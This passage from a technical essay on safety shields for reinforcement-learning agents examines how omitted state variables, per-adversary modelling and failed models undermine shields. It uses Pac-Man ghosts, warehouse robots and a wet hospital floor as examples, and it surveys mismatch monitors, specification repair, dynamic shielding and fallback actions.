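| Pinky | normally four tiles ahead of PAC-MAN | PAC-MAN's direction |
| Inky | a tile that depends on PAC-MAN and Blinky | PAC-MAN's direction and Blinky's position |
| Clyde | PAC-MAN if at least eight tiles away, otherwise Clyde's own corner | little, if the near zone ends at eight tiles |

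Zones can work well when their borders match the adversary's rule, as in Clyde's case. If the border were at five tiles, the far zone would include two opposite behaviours.

The ghosts also follow a timer. On the first level, they head for their corners for 7 seconds and then chase PAC-MAN for 20. They do this twice, then head for their corners for 5 seconds and chase him for 20. After another 5 seconds of heading for their corners, they chase him for good. Without interruptions, they spend 24 of the first 84 seconds heading for their corners. Suppose a ghost reaches a junction where chasing means turning left and going to its corner means turning right. If its visits are spread evenly over those 84 seconds, the counts give probabilities of about 0.71 for left and 0.29 for right. But a chasing ghost always turns left there, and after 84 seconds the ghost only chases.

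These probabilities reflect missing information rather than chance. The arcade game is so predictable that players memorise long routes. Even the ghosts' wandering after PAC-MAN eats an energizer only looks random, because the game restarts it from the same value on every level and after every lost life. An agent that can observe the time may learn when a junction is safe, but the shield still uses the average.

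Omitting a single bit of state can make a model underestimate risk. In a constructed warehouse example, robots never turn round inside an aisle. The agent stops for five steps at one end of an aisle while another robot, five cells away, drives towards it. A behaviour model that records position but not direction combines counts of robots passing both ways, so it gives the robot a probability of 0.5 of moving in each direction at each step. The modelled risk of a collision within five steps is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, but the real risk is 100% if the agent stays where it is.

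*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* avoids this error because its states record each adversary's chosen route until the adversary reaches its next decision point, where its choice depends only on its location. The paper leaves out cooperative and truly adverse behaviour, which it notes may require more information about the arena. An adversary that reacts to its own history would also require a different construction.

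An adversary can react to the agent's progress as well. In Pac-Man, for example, Inky leaves the pen after the player eats 30 dots, so observations from the opening seconds would only show him inside it. People could react to the shield itself. If drivers learn that a shielded car always brakes for them, they may cut in front of it more often than they did when the engineers collected the data.

### Two ghosts in one corridor

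Modelling adversaries one at a time can hide a danger even if every behaviour model is perfect. In a constructed example, PAC-MAN stands in the middle of a seven-cell corridor with no side exits, and a ghost stands at each end. PAC-MAN moves first in each round, and then each ghost moves one cell towards him. Nobody can pass through anyone else.

If the left ghost is alone, PAC-MAN can walk out at the right end and stay ahead of it. He can even take a step towards the ghost first and still turn back in time. The same holds in mirror image for the right ghost. The minimal risk of every move is therefore zero in both single-ghost models, and the formula used by Jansen and colleagues gives a combined risk of

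$$0 + 0 - 0 \times 0 = 0.$$

With both ghosts present, they catch PAC-MAN by the third round whatever he does. The shield computes no risk when capture is certain.

The formula treats the two crashes as independent, but the error would remain even if the ghosts moved independently. Each minimal risk assumes the best escape from one ghost, and PAC-MAN can't follow two escape routes at once. If $A$ and $B$ are the events of being caught by each ghost, the separate calculations guarantee only that

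$$\min_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(A \cup B) \;\ge\; \max\Big(\min_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(A),\; \min_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(B)\Big).$$

The true risk can be anywhere from this lower limit up to 1. The formula can also overstate the risk. For example, if two robots drive in a tight convoy, the agent might hit either both or neither. If the probability of a collision is 0.1 in each model, the true risk is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.19.

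This casts some doubt on Jansen and colleagues' explanation that the ten-step horizon caused the weak results with three and four ghosts. A longer horizon wouldn't help in the corridor, because each single-ghost model contains an open exit at any horizon. Their experiments don't show how much the short horizon and the separate models each contributed. Comparing a joint model with separate ones in a small maze, at the same horizon, would show this.

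### How much a worst-case model can save

Modeling an adversary as an opponent that may make any listed move at any time, as Könighofer and colleagues did with the second drone, can limit the damage from omitted dynamics. The model then covers any behavior produced by a timer, memory or reaction that affects only which move the adversary chooses. The following example shows how this would work in the arcade game.

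| Left out of the model | Does a worst-case model still protect PAC-MAN? |
|---|---|
| whether a ghost is chasing or heading for its corner | yes |
| Inky's dependence on Blinky's position | yes, if both are in the same game |
| two ghosts closing a corridor | yes, if both are in the same game |
| Blinky's extra speed | only if the model allows the faster moves |
| PAC-MAN's delay when eating a dot | only if the model allows the slower moves |
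| a ghost leaving the pen | only if the model contains that ghost and allows its release |

Solving a separate game for each ghost would repeat the mistake in the corridor, because PAC-MAN would be in the winning region of both games and still have no way out.

The same approach works for the hospital hall. If the model includes 0.40 as a possible risk, a shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks the crossing, and the agent's timing no longer matters. But someone has to know about the wet floor to put 0.40 in the model. The 20,000 samples don't show this risk because they contain only a mixture of wet and dry crossings.

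A model that allows for everything the omitted dynamics could do may make a shield impossible. For example, if all four ghosts cooperate and can always move at Blinky's top speed, PAC-MAN may have no winning region. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can't be computed if no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements where possible. The designer may then have to return to probabilities and accept that some of them depend on things the model leaves out.

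The worst-case guarantee also ends once the environment makes a move that isn't on the model's list. From then on, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action, whereas a shield that computes risks keeps using estimates that may be roughly right. The people who write the list usually also chose the model's variables, so a dependency they overlooked is likely to be missing from both.

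## Can a wrong fragment be detected and repaired?

A designer who has overlooked a dependency may still find out about it, because the shield's model makes a prediction at every step. The simplest monitor compares that prediction with what happens. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and ends up in $s'$, the monitor raises an alarm whenever

$$\hat P(\alpha(s),a)(\alpha(s')) = 0,$$

that is, whenever the model rules out the observed step. For a shield based on a safety game, the alarm goes off when the environment automaton enters its error state. Either version costs one lookup per step.

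In the water tank, the alarm would go off during the pressure surge, an hour before the overflow. In the arcade game, it would go off the first time Blinky moved farther than the model allows, perhaps while he was still far behind PAC-MAN.

But the warning can come too late. If a model assumes that a robot's brakes always work, the first observation to contradict it may come when the robot rolls off the loading dock. A change in probabilities triggers no alarm, because the model already treated every outcome as possible. The shield for the hospital hall uses a collision probability of about 3% per crossing, so a collision caused by a wet floor can't be distinguished from one the model already allows for. Softmax estimates give every move some probability, so an adversary's choice of move can never trigger the alarm. With plain counts, an alarm may only mean that there was too little data.

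Comparing observed frequencies with the model's probabilities catches some of these changes. In the constructed warehouse, the other robot should go from e to d with probability 0.6 when the agent is in the west zone. If it does so 40 times in 50 visits, something has probably changed, because the chance of 40 or more under the model is about 1 in 450. This test uses the robot's ordinary moves, so it doesn't require a collision.

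### Testing a variable that was left out

A frequency test shows that the model is wrong but not what is missing. For that, one can go through logged data and ask whether an omitted variable $y$ helps to predict the next reduced state $\xi'$ once the current reduced state $\xi$ and the action $a$ are known. In an exact quotient it can't, because merged states have the same probabilities of moving between reduced states:

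$$\Pr(\xi' \mid \xi, a, y) = \Pr(\xi' \mid \xi, a).$$

Six of the 200 simulated crossings of the hospital hall ended in a collision. Suppose the log also records that the floor was wet in ten crossings, and that four of the six collisions happened in those ten. If the floor made no difference, the chance of at least four collisions happening in the wet crossings would be about one in 22,000 by Fisher's exact test. So the 200 crossings, though too few to estimate the average risk usefully, are enough to show that the risk differs between wet and dry floors.

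The designer can then add whether the floor is wet to the fragment and estimate the two risks separately. With 2,000 crossings, typical counts would be 40 collisions in 100 wet crossings and 19 in 1,900 dry ones. The 95% intervals for the collision risk are 0.30 to 0.50 on a wet floor and 0.006 to 0.016 on a dry one. With a risk limit of 0.05, the shield now blocks the hall when the floor is wet and opens it when the floor is dry, provided the shield can observe the floor at run time.

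Testing many variables requires a stricter threshold, because some will seem to matter by chance. With 20 candidate variables at this one crossing, the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by 20 to give 0.0025, and the floor passes easily. With the same 20 variables at 1,000 combinations of state and action, the threshold falls to 2.5 in a million, and the floor no longer passes. It would pass with twice as much data in the same proportions.

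This test requires somebody to have recorded the variable. If nobody did, a partial remedy is to test whether earlier reduced states improve the prediction, which they won't if the current reduced state is sufficient. In the aisle where robots never turn round, for example, a robot's previous and current cells together predict its next one exactly. This method can detect hidden conditions that last for a while and affect what the shield observes, but not conditions that change independently at every step.

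### How long a rare danger stays hidden

Suppose an engineer wants to rule out a collision probability of 0.001 or more for some action in some state. If the probability were exactly 0.001, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ independent visits would be $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

About 3,000 visits without a collision are therefore needed, and in general roughly $3/p$ for any small probability $p$. If one collision occurs, about 4,700 visits are needed.

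These visits must all be to the same state, with the same action and under the condition in question. If the danger exists only on a wet floor and 5% of crossings are wet, 3,000 wet crossings take about 60,000 crossings in total. A fleet making 1,000 crossings a day would need two months to test one action in one place. Even then, a collision risk of 0.0009 per wet crossing could remain, which gives a 59% chance of at least one collision over 1,000 wet crossings.

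Logs from a shielded agent also contain few or no examples of the actions that the shield blocks. The designer therefore can't use these logs to establish that a blocked action is harmless, or that it would become more dangerous under a relaxed threshold.

### When the model has just failed

An alarm means that the shield's restrictions come from a wrong model, so it is unclear what the shield should do next. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, address this problem with a method they call justified speculative control. The engineer describes the system by its control choices and differential equations for its motion, then uses a theorem prover to show that the permitted choices always keep it safe. A program derives two run-time tests from the proof. The controller monitor $CM(a, s)$ checks whether action $a$ is among the choices proved safe in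 state $s$. The model monitor $MM(s_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, s_i)$ checks whether the last observed step fits the equations.

At step $i$, the agent may take action $a$ if

$$CM(a, s_i) \;\lor\; \neg MM(s_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, s_i).$$

The agent may act freely only when the step it has just observed contradicts the model. If that step fits the model, the agent may take only actions proved safe, whatever happened earlier. In the tank example, the agent could choose freely for one decision after the surge, whereas the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues would stay off. Even one free decision can be unsafe if it opens a valve that must then stay open for three seconds.

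The rule also keeps the agent restricted when the model is wrong in a way that the last step didn't reveal. For example, a loaded robot that hasn't yet braked is still limited to actions proved safe for an empty one. The model monitor can also give a false alarm if certain simplifications were used to derive it, and the rule would then lift the restriction even though the model was right.

The safety theorem covers only environments that the model describes accurately. Fulton and Platzer tested what happens when the model is wrong, using a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its speed. With 5% probability, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together than the equations allow. Out of 12,848 starting states, three to seven led to a crash under the learned policy, depending on the length of training, compared with more than 10,500 under ordinary Q-learning.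 However, from at least 96% of starting states, the follower dropped so far back that it lost the leader.

After a mismatch, one variant rewards the agent for reducing the gap between the model's predictions and the observations, which should lead it back to familiar states. This helped slightly, reducing crashes from 41 to 34 when half of all steps had errors. Fulton and Platzer note in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018) that safety guarantees don't hold after a mismatch unless the size of the deviation is bounded.

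Neither version changes the model. A sequel, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), does so in a limited way, by starting with several candidate models and discarding each one as soon as an observed step contradicts it. The agent may take only actions that are safe according to every remaining candidate, and it can favour safe actions that would help tell the candidates apart. If one candidate is accurate, it is never discarded, so the agent stays safe throughout.

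One test used the car, with an unknown factor that multiplied its acceleration and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while justified speculative control had 204. The method also earned more reward. With this method, a missing influence can be added to the model only at design time. The paper's tools can add a disturbance to the equations or turn a fixed obstacle into a moving one, and make the matching changes to the safety proof. At run time, the method only chooses among the models included at design time. If the observations rule out all of them, the published algorithm has no model left on which to base a restriction, so it permits every action.

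### Rewriting the assumptions

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, instead change the model during operation. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a fragment of linear temporal logic in which a specification has the form "if the environment keeps to these assumptions, the system keeps these guarantees":

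$$\Big(\theta^e \wedge G\rho^e \wedge \bigwedge_i GF\,J^e_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^s \wedge G\rho^s \wedge \bigwedge_j GF\,J^s_j\Big).$$

The superscripts stand for environment and system. On each side, $\theta$ is a condition on the start, $\rho$ is a rule for each step, and each $J$ is a condition that must hold infinitely often, written $GF$ because $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". A program can compute a winning region for such a specification in polynomial time, while the general problem for linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time.

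Their main example is a pump in a mine. It must run after high water and stay off after methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, because otherwise the two rules would conflict. A checker watches for violations of the assumptions. When one occurs, the agent pauses and the repair begins:

1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
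2. A second program checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they are, it computes a new shield.
3. If they aren't, it produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees, and the check repeats.

In the mine example, the repair drops the assumption and requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. Logic alone doesn't determine which of the two rules to weaken. The paper weakens the water rule because it treats pumping in methane as the greater danger.

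The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption held, then moved to one where it could fail. The table shows results in the second mine, averaged over ten training runs for the learning agents.

| Controller | Reward | Episodes satisfying the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| deep Q-learning, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| the same, original shield, any action allowed when the rules conflict | −747 | 0% |
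| the same, shield repaired during operation | −765 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no shield | −691 | 1% |
| fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The agent with the original shield spent 99% of its time in states where the rules didn't conflict, but it still failed nearly every episode because a single violation fails the episode. The repair reduced reward only slightly. But the success rate measures compliance with the repaired rules, which no longer require pumping when water and methane are both present. The repaired shield therefore guarantees less, and the mine may flood in that situation, which nobody foresaw.

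Some assumptions can't trigger a repair because no finite observation can refute them. For example, to guarantee that high water always recedes eventually, the specification has to assume that methane clears for two consecutive steps again and again. Even if this hasn't happened for a long time, it still could, so the checker can only warn about the delay.

The second experiment used Seaquest, a submarine game, modified so that oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to 48 of 64 units. Shields based on the old rate kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in at most 1% of test episodes. The repaired shield did so in every episode, and its agent scored 59 points on average, compared with 76 for an agent whose shield had the correct rule from the start. With five training runs each, that difference is well within the noise. Agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which use no shield,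 also never ran out of oxygen, but they scored only 20 and 22.

The method adjusted the logic of variables that the engineers had supplied, rather than discovering an unknown dependency. The full specification in the paper's appendix already contains a variable called `faster_rate`, a rule that oxygen falls by two units per step when that variable is on, and assumptions that it never switches on. The logged repair deleted one of those assumptions and dropped the duty to keep rescuing divers at the two deepest levels. In the hospital, the method could drop an assumption that the floor is always dry, but it couldn't add the floor to a model that lacked it.

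Most other adaptive shields are even more limited. According to Georgescu and colleagues, the method in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) adjusts bounded parameters within a fixed proof. Brorholt and colleagues re-estimate only the probabilities, so their estimate for the hall would converge to another average of wet and dry conditions.

### Learning what to remember

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga et al.) comes closest to adding a missing variable. Its shield starts with no model of the environment. A program builds one by merging points in a tree of the agent's experience, as in the automata learning described earlier, and the model can have several states for the same observation. If crossing the hall ends badly only after a cleaning machine has passed, the program can learn one state for "machine has passed" and another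 for "it hasn't", even though nobody defined a variable for it.

The standard merging algorithm treats two points as equivalent until it finds a difference between them, which blocks many harmless actions early in training. Waga and colleagues merge two points only if they share a sufficiently long continuation, and they treat every untried action as safe. The shield therefore blocks an action only after the agent has had an accident in that state or in one that the program treats as equivalent.

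In each of seven simulated tasks, with 30 runs per task, dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing game, the number fell by about 77% compared with no shield. In a grid with a second robot that moves at random, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The finished controllers in that grid were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. The authors suspect that the shield had generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. Learning the automaton lengthened training by up to two and a half hours.

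The method assumes that the moves of the agent and the environment determine the outcome, so the researchers removed all other randomness from their test tasks. A hidden condition that leaves no trace in those moves breaks this assumption. If nobody sees the cleaning machine, the log will contain two identical sequences of moves, only one of which ends in a collision, and no automaton of this type can fit both. A new sensor then has to supply the missing information.

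### Braking, landing and other last resorts

The agent must still act until someone repairs the model. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for states outside the winning region, either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. The safest available action is a poor choice after an alarm, because the shield ranks the actions using the model that has just failed. In the hospital example, this ranking led the shield to force the robot across a wet floor.

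A fixed action avoids the ranking but has dynamics of its own. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a car with braking force $B$ faces a disturbance of at most $d$, such as a slippery road, and can stop in time only if the distance to the obstacle is greater than

$$\frac{v^2}{2(B - d)}.$$

At 20 metres per second with $B = 8$ and no disturbance, the stopping distance is 25 metres. With $d = 4$, it is 50 metres. If the shield starts to brake 30 metres from the obstacle because its model assumes a dry road, a car on the slippery road hits the obstacle at almost 13 metres per second. Braking is the right action, but the model's omission of the disturbance, which made braking necessary, also makes the shield brake too late.

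A fallback can also be dangerous in ways that the original safety property doesn't mention. A car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. A drone that lands to avoid a building may come down on a road. A robot that stops in an aisle will be hit if the robot driving towards it can't stop. The designer therefore has to trace the fallback's dependencies as well, starting from everything that could go wrong while the agent carries it out. The fallback also has to begin early enough to succeed under the worst plausible conditions.

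Some systems have no safe resting state. If the water tank contains 50 litres, leaving the valve closed can empty it in 50 seconds, and leaving it open can overfill it in 25. Closing the valve gives an operator more time, but both times are calculated from the bounds on inflow and outflow, which the pressure surge has just shown to be unreliable.
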